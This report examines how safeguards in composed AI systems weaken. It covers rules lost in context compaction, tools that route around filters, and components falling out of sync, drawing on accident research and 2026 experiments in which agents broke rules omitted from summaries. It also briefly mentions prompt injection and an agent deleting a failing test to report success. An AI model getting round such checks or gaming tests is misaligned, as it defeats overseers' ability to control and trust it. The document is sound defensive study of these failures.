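# Constraint erosion, harness bypass and component desynchronization: how safeguards in composed AI systems weaken over time

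## What a composed AI system is and three ways its safeguards weaken

In a composed AI system, one or more AI models work together with other parts, such as written instructions, stored notes, software tools, filters, monitoring programs and people. These systems are better known as "compound AI systems". In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) defined a compound AI system as one that handles AI tasks through several interacting components, including repeated calls to models, retrievers (programs that fetch documents) and external tools. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey, lists "multi-agent systems", "language model pipelines" and "language model programs" as terms that researchers often use for much the same thing.

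A composed AI system usually operates under constraints, which are rules that limit what it may do. Its safeguards are the components meant to enforce those rules. Safeguards can weaken even when nobody decides to remove them. Drift occurs when many small changes move the whole system away from its intended safety design, though none of them is a decision to make it less safe.

### The parts of the system

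Imagine a company that sells and services boilers. Its assistant answers customers by e-mail under one firm rule: never send customer data outside the company. (Customers may of course hear about their own orders. The rule forbids every other way out.)

The central component is a language model, which the company rents from an AI developer. It writes the replies and picks each next step. The prompt contains the company's standing instructions to the model. The memory keeps notes between conversations, such as a customer's preference for phone calls. The assistant uses tools to look up orders, book service visits and send e-mail. A filter, a short piece of ordinary code, scans each outgoing e-mail and blocks it if it contains the customer number of anyone but the recipient. A monitor logs what the assistant does and alerts staff to odd patterns, but it cannot stop anything. An employee, the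 human approver, must agree before the assistant sends e-mail to any address that the company has no record of.

The harness is the software around the model that determines what the model sees, remembers and can do. Some papers call it a scaffold. Much of the published work on real harnesses concerns coding agents, which edit and run software for a user. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven harnesses and found that their safeguards varied widely. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system of roughly 100 lines, has little beyond limits on cost and the number of steps. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, combines written policy rules, a second model that reviews risky commands, and a sandbox, through which the operating system restricts the files and network connections a command can reach. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*,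 sets a minimum standard: a system counts as an agent harness only if at least one of its controls does not depend on the model's obedience. The boiler company's system meets this condition because its filter works even if the model disobeys the prompt.

### Where the rule can live

A rule is probably hardest to lose by accident when it is trained into the model. If the developer has trained the model to be discreet with personal data, the model carries that habit into every conversation, however long. But the habit is general, so it doesn't specify which firms count as outside this particular company, and the company doesn't control it. When the developer replaces the model, the new model's habit may be somewhat stronger or weaker.

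Prompt text is the easiest form of safeguard to add and the easiest to lose. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges this weakness in the guidance for its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes instruction files as context rather than enforced configuration, with no guarantee of strict compliance. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) calls an instruction the wrong tool for preventing anything that must never happen, because the model usually follows it but may not in a long session, in an ambiguous situation or under manipulation. Neither page gives a failure rate, but a vendor has little motive to exaggerate how often its product disregards instructions.

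A rule in the prompt can also lose force even if its wording doesn't change. Anthropic observes that in shared projects every team adds its own instructions and nobody deletes any, and that as the file grows, the model follows the important lines less reliably. Replacing one set of instructions with another can remove safeguards entirely. Though a custom "output style" in Claude Code sounds like a matter of tone, installing one by default removes the standard instructions on security concerns and on running tests before declaring work complete.

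Memory can also fail less noticeably, when a saved note doesn't reach the model. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file at the start of a session. If the boiler company's assistant worked the same way, a note about customer data on line 230 would be stored on disk but have no effect until the model opened the file.

Safeguards written in code are far less likely to be forgotten than instructions in a prompt. A filter runs regardless of what the model produces, even when the prompt is crowded or has been summarized. But it covers only the actions and data formats that its programmers anticipated. Some designers try to compensate by testing their rules. Barbaste and colleagues report that policy rules in Codex can include examples of commands they should and should not match, and that the software checks the rules against these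 examples each time it loads them. This catches a badly written rule, but not a new kind of action that no rule mentions.

A person can recognise a case that nobody foresaw, such as a plausible e-mail from a customer's estranged brother, but their attention wears out. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for building controls into the architecture of AI agents, draws on vigilance research to argue that people who face a high rate of alerts either approve them by reflex or stop responding. Software can also keep applying a person's single decision to later actions. In Mistral Vibe, another of the eleven harnesses, a user's "always allow" now persists across sessions.

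### Three small changes

*Constraint erosion* is the gradual loss of a constraint's effect on what the system does, even if its text survives somewhere. Suppose a supervisor asks the assistant to work through four hundred old complaints and mentions at the start that the independent repair firms the company hires count as outside the company. After some hours, the conversation no longer fits into the context, the text the model has in front of it when it produces its next step. The harness then performs compaction, replacing the earlier text with a shorter summary so that the task can continue. The summary keeps the number of complaints handled and the template for apologies but omits the remark about repair firms. The prompt still forbids sending customer data outside the company, but the context no longer includes the information that repair firms count as outside. The assistant e-mails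 one of them a customer's name, telephone number and complaint history. The filter finds no customer number in the message, and the approver never sees it because the firm's address is on record.

*Harness bypass* happens when an action takes effect without passing the check meant to cover it. In spring the company starts sending spare parts by courier, and management decides that couriers may receive only a name and an address. An engineer gives the assistant a booking tool that sends a form straight to the courier's server. The form has a free-text field for delivery notes, which the assistant fills with the customer's door code and the medical reason why the heating is urgent. The filter checks only outgoing e-mail, so it never runs on the form. *SARC* makes the general point that a check on the model's text output does not govern a system that acts through tools.

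*Component desynchronization* occurs when one component has changed and another still relies on how the first used to be. The boiler company's database team replaces its eight-digit customer numbers with a mixture of letters and digits, but the filter keeps searching for eight digits. It runs on every message, raises no error and finds nothing. The monitor's count of blocked e-mails falls to zero, which a busy manager may well mistake for an improvement.

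There are frequent opportunities for this last kind of change, at least in coding agents. Barbaste and colleagues compared eight harnesses with their versions from three months earlier. Codex had grown from 621,000 to about 1.12 million lines of code, and Mistral Vibe had grown by 77 percent. A safeguard designed around the rest of the system in April was therefore operating in a rather different system by July, although the growth alone does not prove that any two parts became mismatched.

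### How one weakness produces another

The courier tool is a bypass, but it began as a desynchronization. The filter's designers assumed that text could leave only by e-mail, and nobody updated the filter when the list of tools changed. Many cases that involve a new tool will fit both labels, and it is not worth arguing over which is right. The labels are useful because they point to different repairs. Erosion requires putting the rule back where the model will read it, a bypass requires moving the check onto the new route, and a desynchronized filter that searches for an obsolete number format needs a new pattern.

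Erosion can also make an existing bypass harmful. While the supervisor's remark is in the context, the model may keep complaint details out of the delivery notes, so the unguarded field does no harm. Once compaction removes the remark, the field starts to leak those details. The influence can also run the other way. An engineer who wants a shorter prompt might delete the sentence about customer data because the filter is supposed to handle it, which was true when the filter was written but no longer is.

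*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a compositional safety failure as unsafe behaviour that appears only when several changes, each safe alone, are active together. In the paper's small example, a rule lets every member of an authorised group use a set of bank accounts. One update, to the prompt, adds Bob to the group. Another, to the memory, adds an account at a certain bank to the set. Bob can reach that account only when both updates are active, so a reviewer who examined them one at a time would have passed both.

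Designers can build such dependencies into the harness. Hermes, an open-source agent studied by Barbaste and colleagues, skips its check for dangerous commands when they run inside an isolated container, but restores the check once someone connects a folder on the host computer to that container. The boiler company's filter has no such link to the list of tools.

### Attacks, flawed goals and deliberate changes

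Drift differs from an attack in that nobody has to intend harm. If a customer hides instructions in an e-mail and the assistant obeys them and forwards the order database, that is an attack known as prompt injection. To study drift alone, Zhang and colleagues excluded any update that an attacker had crafted. In practice the two overlap, because an attacker can exploit a gap that drift has opened. To distinguish them, an investigator can ask whether the data would have left the company without the hostile message.

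A flawed goal in the model is a different problem from erosion. Suppose the developer had trained the assistant's model on customer satisfaction scores, and the model had learned that disclosing more than it should earns better scores. It might then break the rule even when the rule is in its context. Most existing frameworks for loss of control over AI concentrate on problems inside the model, such as deception and scheming, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). One way to distinguish the two problems is to put the missing rule back into the context. If the behaviour stops, erosion is the likelier explanation. This test is only rough, because models sometimes disregard rules that are in their context.

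A deliberate, announced change of policy may leave customers less protected than drift does, but somebody chose it and can answer for it. Management's decision to give couriers names and addresses was such a change. The leak through the delivery notes was not, because although an engineer chose to add the tool involved in both, nobody decided that medical details should leave the company. For the same reason, a rule's disappearance from a prompt is not enough to establish drift. Barbaste and colleagues found that the newest prompts for Codex no longer contained the rule against committing changes (saving them to a project's version history), but that feature flags, which are settings in the software, had replaced it, so a comparison of the prompts alone would have recorded the rule as lost.

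A single mistake that is soon corrected is a lapse, not drift, as when a technician switches the filter off by accident on Tuesday and a colleague restores it on Wednesday. The mistake would become part of a drift if nobody restored the filter and other people started to build things that rely on it being off.

### An unsettled vocabulary

Researchers have not agreed on names for any of this. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, use "constraint drift" to mean that a safety rule loses its "operational force" during a task. In their definition, a rule keeps that force as long as the agent has the rule before it when it acts, the rule stays attached to whatever permission the agent is using, a person or program can test the action's effect against the rule, and an investigator can later work out how the rule was applied. This covers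 erosion and much of bypass, but within one run of a system rather than over months of changes to it. They separate constraint drift from prompt injection and from flawed goals, as above. The distinction is less clear than the definition suggests, since one of their five modes of drift includes an agent that deletes a failing test to report success, which many researchers would call reward hacking.

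In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) use "constraint erosion" more narrowly, for rules missing from the summary after compaction. In one of their benchmarks, the first summary left out about a third of the rules. The wider sense also covers prompts that have grown too long and approvers who have stopped reading. *Agent Drift* (2026) uses "agent drift" for a decline in agents' behaviour over long interactions, whether or not a safety rule is involved.

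### Kinds of evidence

Theories from accident research and software engineering can explain why competent people let a system's safeguards weaken, and what to look for, but not how often this happens in AI systems. Controlled experiments can show that a particular change causes a particular failure. For example, Zhang and colleagues ran each task with neither update, with each one alone and with both, and counted a failure with both only if the other three runs were safe. This design cannot show how often such pairs of updates occur together in a working company.

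Simulation results need more caution. *Agent Drift* reports a median of 73 interactions before drift becomes detectable, but this figure comes from 847 simulated workflows. It therefore follows from the simulation's assumptions, not from observations of deployed systems.

Replayed traces are recordings of agents' actions that researchers run a check on afterwards. They can show what the check would have caught, but not what the agent would have done next if the check had stopped it. Usage records from real work can show how often users approve an agent's actions and whether that changes with experience, but rarely whether a given approval was wise. Incident reports show that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, and sometimes how, but they cover only failures that somebody noticed and chose to disclose. Studies of the organisations that build these systems can help explain why nobody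 is responsible for a filter or why nobody responds to a warning. Tests of countermeasures can show whether a measure catches a known kind of loss, but usually on tasks that its inventors selected.

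## Theories of drift from accident research and software engineering

Accident researchers studied how safeguards decay in ferries, chemical plants, airliners and space shuttles long before anyone connected a language model to tools. Software engineers separately discussed programs whose code no longer matched their design. The two groups mostly agree that ordinary, competent work can weaken a safeguard. They disagree about how this happens, and especially about whether anyone has to break a rule.

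### Pressure from cost and effort

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes everyday work as movement within a space that has three limits: bankruptcy, a workload that staff will not accept, and the limit of safe performance. Instructions never settle every detail, so people try things out, such as doing two tasks in a different order or skipping a step that seems pointless. Rasmussen compares these variations to the random movement of gas molecules. But managers press for lower costs, and workers find ways to do the job with less effort. Together, these pressures push work away from bankruptcy and overload, and therefore towards the limit of safe performance.

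People may not notice how close they are to that limit. Hazardous plants usually have several layers of defence, so breaching one has no immediate effect. Each person's limit also depends on which defences others have already weakened. Rasmussen illustrated this with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry carried too many passengers. Operations managers had moved the ship to a route with a different kind of berth, which changed the docking procedure, and were pressing the crew to hurry. Each group was trying to run its own part of the business efficiently, and none could see the combined effect.

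He concluded that if an extra precaution had blocked the final mistake, another mistake would very likely have triggered the accident later. He based this on the histories of disasters such as Zeebrugge, Bhopal and Chernobyl. It is a plausible reading of them, but he did not measure it.

Cost also has an advantage over safety because managers can see it. In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker points out that an early arrival brings an immediate, measurable benefit, while it is hard to tell how much safety the airline gave up to get it. If the aircraft lands safely, the decision looks safe too. He calls the result "drift into failure", a slow movement of operations towards the edge of what is safe, and his main example is Alaska Airlines flight 261.

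The aircraft, an MD-80, crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after the mechanism that tilted the horizontal part of its tail broke. In this mechanism, a nut travelled along a large screw, the jackscrew, and the nut's thread wore away because it didn't have enough grease. The manufacturer originally recommended greasing the assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. The table shows how the schedule changed after that, using Dekker's figures. A, B and C checks are an airline's routine inspections, with A the most frequent.

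| Year | What changed | Flight hours between greasings |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | Manufacturer's recommendation | 300–350 |
| 1985 | Greasing at every second B check | 700 |
| 1987 | B checks move from every 350 hours to every 500 | 1,000 |
| 1988 | B checks end, and greasing moves to every eighth A check | 1,000 |
| 1991 | A checks move from every 125 hours to every 150 | 1,200 |
| 1994 | A checks move to every 200 hours | 1,600 |
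| 1996 | Greasing gets its own schedule of every eight months, with no limit on hours | About 2,550 |

The final interval between greasings of the jackscrew was about eight and a half times the original 300 hours. In 1987, 1991 and 1994 it grew because planners had lengthened the time between the whole inspections that included the greasing, so they may not have considered the jackscrew at all.

The interval between wear tests grew in the same way. Alaska had been measuring the play between nut and screw every 2,500 hours, well within the manufacturer's recommendation of 3,600. By 1985 the interval was 5,000 hours, and by 1996 it was about 9,550. At the accident aircraft's last test, in 1997, the play was at the permitted maximum of 0.040 inches, and the rules did not make clear what mechanics should do about a part at the limit. Six days and several shifts later, after a second, more favourable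 measurement, the airline returned the aircraft to service with the old parts.

This is a very plain example of constraint erosion. The requirement to grease the jackscrew stayed in the documents throughout but had less and less effect on the jackscrew.

Both theories, however, are about how people respond to pressures such as tight budgets, so neither can explain why a compaction step drops a sentence about repair firms. They may explain why an engineer chose a shorter summary to save money, or why nobody went back to check what it left out. Finding out how far AI developers work under such pressures would require evidence about those companies.

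### How a warning becomes normal

Cost pressure alone doesn't explain why people carry on after seeing a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan examined that question in *The Challenger Launch Decision*. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, when hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had found gas damage to O-rings after earlier flights. Vaughan argued that the launch was a disastrous mistake but that nobody was guilty of misconduct.

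She calls what happened the "normalization of deviance", a cycle that repeated across flights. A shuttle came back with signs of possible danger, which officials formally acknowledged. Engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the next shuttle flew. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes one of the repairs, a heat-resistant putty that served as an additional sealant. The shuttles kept returning, so the repairs seemed to work, and NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. When engineers warned about the cold before Challenger's last launch, they lacked the data to persuade the managers.

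The O-ring damage also did not stand out among the shuttle's other anomalies. In a later chapter, *System Effects*, Vaughan noted that NASA treated the shuttle as an operational vehicle although it was still experimental, and that many of its parts showed anomalies on every mission. The foam debris that preceded the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 did not stand out either, for the same reason.

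Constraints can also erode through normalization. Suppose the boiler company's monitor raises an alert whenever the assistant sends a customer's telephone number to a repair firm. Staff investigate the first alert, find that sharing the number did no harm, and record the alert as acceptable. They then accept each new alert because they accepted the last one.

Reporting systems are a weak defence against gradual drift because people don't report what they consider normal. At Alaska Airlines, according to Dekker, missing a test at 2,500 hours might have counted as an incident before 1985, but by 1996 the approved schedule allowed a far longer interval. Mechanics often greased the jackscrew at night, outdoors, from the basket of a lift truck, through an opening that barely fit one hand. The mechanic who last did the job on the accident aircraft had started wearing a head lamp. Nobody reported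 these conditions, because the job had always been done that way. A monitor that compares each week with the week before has the same weakness, because its baseline shifts along with the system.

Suppose the boiler company's filter misses one forbidden message in a thousand, and the company lets engineers make any change that raises the current failure rate by no more than 25 percent. They make ten changes over two years, each of which raises the rate by 20 percent. Every change is within the tolerance, but together they multiply the failure rate by 1.2 to the tenth power, or about 6.2, so the filter now misses about six forbidden messages in a thousand.

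If reviewers had compared each change with the original rate, they would have stopped the second one, because two 20 percent increases raise the rate by 44 percent. Real changes may not compound this way. If each added 20 percent of the original rate, ten of them would triple it, and some changes might cancel each other out. The increases can also differ in size. At Alaska Airlines, the smallest increase in the greasing interval was 20 percent, while the first at least doubled it.

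### Parts that stop fitting together

Drift can cause problems between units as well as weaken a safeguard. In 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing everyone on board. Scott Snook, a US Army officer, explains the shootdown in *Friendly Fire* (2000) through "practical drift", the gradual separation of local practice from written procedure. Each unit's way of working made sense to that unit, but problems arose when the units had to work together.

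Planners write the rules for a whole operation, assuming that any unit may suddenly depend on any other. In daily work the units have little to do with one another and some of the rules get in the way, so each unit adapts them to its own needs. This does no visible harm, and newcomers learn the adapted version as the proper way to do the job. When something unusual brings the units together, each expects the others to be following the original rules.

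Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* gives details of the shootdown that fit this pattern. The surveillance officer thought she was responsible only for aircraft south of the 36th parallel, while the controller for the area to the north thought the officer was tracking aircraft there too. An Army base controlled the helicopters, and an Air Force base controlled everything else in the airspace. Leveson also tested her theory on the case, with Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*.

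In that theory, safety is a control problem. Any controller, whether a thermostat or an airline's safety manager, needs a goal, ways to affect and observe the process, and a model of how the process behaves. The model may be a single temperature setting or an experienced operator's knowledge. Accidents happen when the controls fail to enforce a safety constraint, and Leveson holds that this most often happens because the controller's model no longer matches the process.

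One way for that to happen is "asynchronous evolution", a term she takes from the accident researcher Jacques Leplat. One part of a system changes, and the parts that depend on it don't. The Ariane 5 rocket flew a different trajectory from Ariane 4, but its engineers had kept the earlier rocket's software for measuring position and movement, and the rocket was lost on its first flight. In another example, the original safety analysis for implanted pacemakers assumed adult patients who would lie quietly while a doctor programmed the device. That assumption failed when doctors began to implant pacemakers in children, although the device was the same. The term also covers a part that deteriorates while others still rely on it.

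Component desynchronization is nearly the same idea. In Leveson's terms, the boiler company's filter was working from an outdated model of the customer numbers.

A system can fail in this way even if every part works as its designers intended. Leveson describes a chemical reactor in England whose computer was programmed to leave all controls as they were and sound an alarm if anything went wrong. A warning about low oil in a gearbox arrived just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the flow low, as programmed, and the reactor overheated. Zhang and colleagues' compositional safety failures have the same structure, but the combination results from updates to the system rather than from timing.

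The mismatches are harder to repair when responsibility is divided. In Leplat's study of the steel industry, which Leveson cites, 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where two groups worked on the same thing, though these were only a small share of all areas. At one plant, a signal between the blast furnace and the transport department stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to fix it. The boiler company's database team and the people who maintain its filter could easily wait for each other in the same way.

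Software engineers described a similar problem in the structure of programs. In *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture*, Perry and Wolf (1992) defined a program's architecture as its elements, the constraints on how they fit together, and the reasons for those constraints. They distinguished two ways it deteriorates. Architectural erosion comes from violating the architecture, which they compared to removing a load-bearing wall. Architectural drift comes from insensitivity to the architecture, as programmers add things without much regard for the overall form. Drift seldom causes a disaster by itself, but it makes the form harder to see, so later programmers are more likely to violate it without realising.

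Their "erosion" is closer to harness bypass than to constraint erosion. The engineer who connected the booking tool directly to the courier's server violated the architecture only if the boiler company's design stated that all outgoing data must pass the filter. Later usage is looser, and *Understanding Architecture Erosion* (2021) applies the word to any divergence between the intended architecture and the one that programmers built.

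Perry and Wolf were laying foundations for a field and did not count how often either process occurs. They suggested writing specifications that distinguish the load-bearing parts from the decorative ones. This seems useful for a harness, where a line of configuration that looks like a convenience may be the only thing that routes an action through a check.

### Whether people knowingly break rules

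Rasmussen thought that workers depart from their instructions all the time, usually with good reason. Whoever writes an instruction has one task in mind, but the person carrying it out has several tasks and too little time. Even operators of nuclear power plants modify their instructions. Civil servants who want to put pressure on their employer can slow work down simply by following every rule. Investigators can therefore nearly always find someone who broke a rule before an accident, and finding that person does little to explain it.

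Members of the commission that investigated *Challenger* thought that NASA's managers had been recklessly "waiving" safety requirements. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan recounts that the waivers were part of a formal procedure, and that she began to suspect the controversial decisions, which outsiders called deviance, had been normal by the standards of people inside NASA. On this account, the managers followed the rules, and the procedure helped make the risk look acceptable.

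Dekker goes further and writes of Alaska Airlines that "No rules were violated, no laws broken", noting that the regulator had agreed to the longer test intervals. That is a fair description of the schedule, but it is harder to apply to the work done under it. By his own account, the recovered jackscrew showed no sign of adequate greasing at the previous interval, and the airline measured wear with a home-made fixture that came nowhere near the manufacturer's specifications. Probably committees loosened the rules and the work fell short even of the looser ones.

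The units Snook studied departed from the written procedure, though people who joined later may not have known it. Leveson is less interested in whether people departed from procedure. A constraint can be missing because nobody identified the hazard, in which case there is nothing to violate.

The disagreement matters for auditing composed AI systems. An auditor who looks for broken rules will find the employee who shares a login to get round the approval step, but will approve the boiler company's ten changes to its filter because each complied with the policy in force. Catching those changes requires comparing the present system with the original design, which will also turn up many sensible improvements that need explaining.

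### The Uber crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, identifies the vehicle as a modified Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's own driving system, with an operator in the driver's seat. The crash is a useful test of the theories because the vehicle originally had several protections against this kind of collision.

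Volvo had built in automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving. Streetsblog USA reports Uber's explanation that Volvo had designed the braking for a human driver and that Uber could not at that time build its own system on top of it. The same arrangement switched off Volvo's function for detecting whether the driver was alert. Uber's system could also brake and steer in an emergency, but according to *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article, its developers had disabled both functions because they behaved erratically.

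That left the people in the car as the remaining safeguard. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two safety operators per vehicle to one, while General Motors' affiliate Cruise used two. Uber's testing unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

That left one person, whose job was to watch the road and intervene. She was looking down towards her phone and, according to Fortune, watching a video on it. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the NTSB's finding that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. According to *Blind Spot*, in the last second and a half the system planned to swerve round her, abandoned the plan when it detected that she was moving into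 the car's way, and began to slow gradually. It alerted the operator about 0.2 seconds before impact.

This case shows the dependence between defences that Rasmussen described. An operator's lapse of attention is much less dangerous in a car that can brake for itself, or with a colleague in the next seat, so each protection that Uber removed made the remaining operator more important. The system also had a clear mismatch in Leveson's sense, because it had come to rely on one person's attention while the function that could have checked that attention was off. Of the three forms of weakening, component desynchronization fits best. Harness bypass does not fit, because no action avoided a working check.

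The case for slow drift is weaker. Developers disabled the braking functions knowingly and for reasons that may have been sound, since a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash. If managers removed the second operator to save money, Rasmussen's cost pressure would explain that step, but a single step doesn't establish a long migration. To show normalization of deviance, an investigator would need evidence that staff had noticed inattentive operators on earlier drives and gradually come to accept them, which a list of disabled functions doesn't provide.

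The crash doesn't settle Rasmussen's claim about triggers either. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If so, better software alone could have prevented this death, even with the other defences still reduced. No one can say whether a different failure would have caused another death.

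### The problem of hindsight

The main objection to all these theories is that people recognise drift only after an accident. An investigator who works backwards from an accident will find small compromises, since every organisation makes them. Other airlines presumably lengthened the intervals between inspections too, but nobody has studied the ones that had no accident. Dekker makes the problem worse when he writes that all open systems are continually adrift inside their safety limits, because if that's true, drift cannot distinguish the systems that fail from those that don't.

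The theories are also flexible enough to fit almost any history. An analyst can call it practical drift if people broke the rules, or conclude that the rules themselves drifted if people kept them. Leveson herself illustrated how much freedom analysts have with the case of an airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 after a pilot typed "R" into the navigation computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. She listed seven logically sufficient explanations for why that entry followed from the clearance the pilot had asked for, ranging from pilot error to the lack of an international standard. She was criticizing investigations that look for a chain of events, but her criticism also applies to accounts of gradual decline.

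Dekker accepts part of the objection. He says only hindsight connects the side effects of such decisions to an actual risk, and he offers his theory as a better way to understand how decisions looked to the people who made them. That is a reasonable aim for a historian, but a company that wants to know whether its own safeguards are drifting needs more.

Leveson's stronger reply, following Rasmussen, is that people who adapt to pressure look for cheaper and easier ways to work, so the direction of their adaptation should be predictable. The theory can therefore be tested on evidence from before any accident. An observer could count every change to a set of safeguards over several years, including at organisations where nothing went wrong. If the changes tightened safeguards as often as they loosened them, or if loosening was no more common where budgets were tight, that would count against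 the pressure theory. Rasmussen's account of layered defences also implies that a defence should decay faster when nobody can see that it has failed, so equal rates of decay would be evidence against that account.

Vaughan's theory depends on evidence from documents written at the time, which should show that people discussed a warning and then accepted the risk. If the documents show instead that managers understood the danger and concealed it, normalization is the wrong explanation for that case. Her work on *Challenger* has stronger evidence of this kind than most studies of drift, because NASA's procedures required people to record their reasons for accepting a risk.

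Asynchronous evolution is easier to check than the other theories, at least in software, because engineers can test it on a copy of a composed AI system in an afternoon, which they could not do with an organization such as a ferry company. If a failure comes from an outdated filter, updating the filter should stop it. If the failure continues, the cause lies elsewhere.

A harder test would be to give reviewers the histories of many systems, each ending before any accident, and ask them which systems later had one. If they did no better than chance, "drift" could still describe accidents afterwards but would be of little use for predicting them. Rasmussen, Vaughan, Snook and Dekker all reasoned chiefly from accidents that had already happened, so their work cannot replace this test.

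Alaska Airlines had some of the data for its own test. Its mechanics measured the play in jackscrews for years, and an increase as greasing became less frequent would have been a warning that didn't depend on hindsight. But nobody required the mechanics to record the measurements, and the manufacturer had shown no interest in seeing them.

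## Experiments on rules that disappear from an agent's context

Experimenters can test for constraint erosion by giving an AI agent the same request twice, once with a rule in its context and once after compaction, and comparing what it does. Researchers who ran such experiments in 2026 found that summaries often leave rules out, although how often depends heavily on the model, the kind of rule and the length of the session. They found much weaker evidence that agents doing ordinary work then break the missing rules.

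### From a full context to a summary

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and can take in only a limited number at once. During a long task, the harness counts the tokens in the context. When the count reaches a threshold, usually 90 to 95 percent of the model's limit according to Salle and colleagues, the harness has a model summarize the history. In most harnesses, this is the same model that is doing the task. The harness then discards the history, opens a fresh context with the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the summary, and tells the model to continue.

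When the context fills up again, the harness summarizes it again, but the first summary has now replaced the early part of the history. If that summary omitted a rule, the second summary can't carry it over unless somebody has restated it since. Some harnesses keep only the latest messages instead of summarizing, so they lose everything from early in the session, including any rules.

Much of the loss probably occurs because the summary is meant to help the agent continue its task. The boiler company's assistant could keep handling complaints without the remark about repair firms, at least until it was about to write to one. Salle and colleagues hypothesize that a model leaves out such rules because it needs them "only to continue correctly". The models they tested did drop rules even though the summarization prompt asked for "constraints, or preferences that should persist".

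### One rule and one forbidden request

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured what agents do after a rule disappears from their context. In one of the nine tasks, the agent is told not to e-mail anyone outside the company, does many routine jobs, and is then asked to e-mail an outside recipient. In some episodes, the harness compacts the history just before that request. A program checks the agent's final tool call, for example the recipient's address, and records whether the call broke the rule, so the result doesn't depend on how compliant the agent sounded.

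Chen ran every task three times with each of seven models under seven conditions, which makes 1,323 episodes. Each percentage in the table comes from 27 episodes.

| Model | Rule in full context | After compaction | No rule given |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 59% | 37% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0% | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 41% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0% | 30% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 33% |
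| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 4% | 63% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| All seven | 0% | 30% | 47% |

DeepSeek and Kimi took the forbidden action more often after compaction than when they had never been given a rule. Chen thinks a summary can drop the rule while making the pending task it forbids look normal. That may be right, but DeepSeek took the action in 16 episodes after compaction and 10 without a rule, a difference that could easily be chance.

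The violations came almost entirely from episodes where the summary had lost the rule. On five of the models, Chen had another language model judge whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it survived and in 38 percent of the 315 where it didn't. These figures include episodes where Chen tried to make the summarizer drop the rule. Several judges rechecked 81 episodes and got nearly the same result, with violations in none of the 18 where the rule survived and in 40 percent of the 63 where it didn't.

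This correlation could be misleading, because a summary that omits the rule may also be worse in other ways. To test this, Chen edited GLM-5.1's summaries by hand. The model broke the rule 60 percent of the time when Chen cut the rule from the summary, but never when Chen put it back into the same summary. This shows that the omission caused the violations, at least for that model.

Chen set a tight limit on the length of the summaries, and the final request always asked for exactly what the rule forbade, so the 30 percent figure is not an estimate of how often deployed agents break rules. When Chen tightened the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that still contained the rule fell from 88 to 23 percent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 percent. A company that allows longer summaries should lose fewer rules, although it will pay for more tokens.

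### Swapping the summarizer

The harness can use one model to write the summary and another to act on it, so Chen also tested combinations of three models on the five tasks with company-specific rules. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule in the 15 episodes run for each combination.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
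| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM had looked immune in the main experiment because it wrote good summaries, but it broke the rule in about half the episodes when it worked from another model's summary. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summarizer and not the agent. The table shows that the summarizer matters more, but the agent matters too. The average violation rate ranges from 9 to 60 percent across summarizers and from 29 to 55 percent across agents. With DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek did.

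A developer who tests a model's safety in one harness therefore learns little about how it will behave in another that summarizes differently. With the summarization component of LangMem, an existing software library, GLM broke the rule in 14 of 20 episodes. A company that moves summarization to a cheaper model has changed a safeguard, even if the model that talks to customers stays the same.

### Which rules go missing

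Five of Chen's nine tasks test arbitrary company rules, such as a $100 limit on purchases or a requirement to write e-mails only in English. The other four test general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations of the company rules by 50 percentage points on average, but violations of the general norms by only 6. Violations of two of the norms, on personal data and on switching off audit logs, did not increase.

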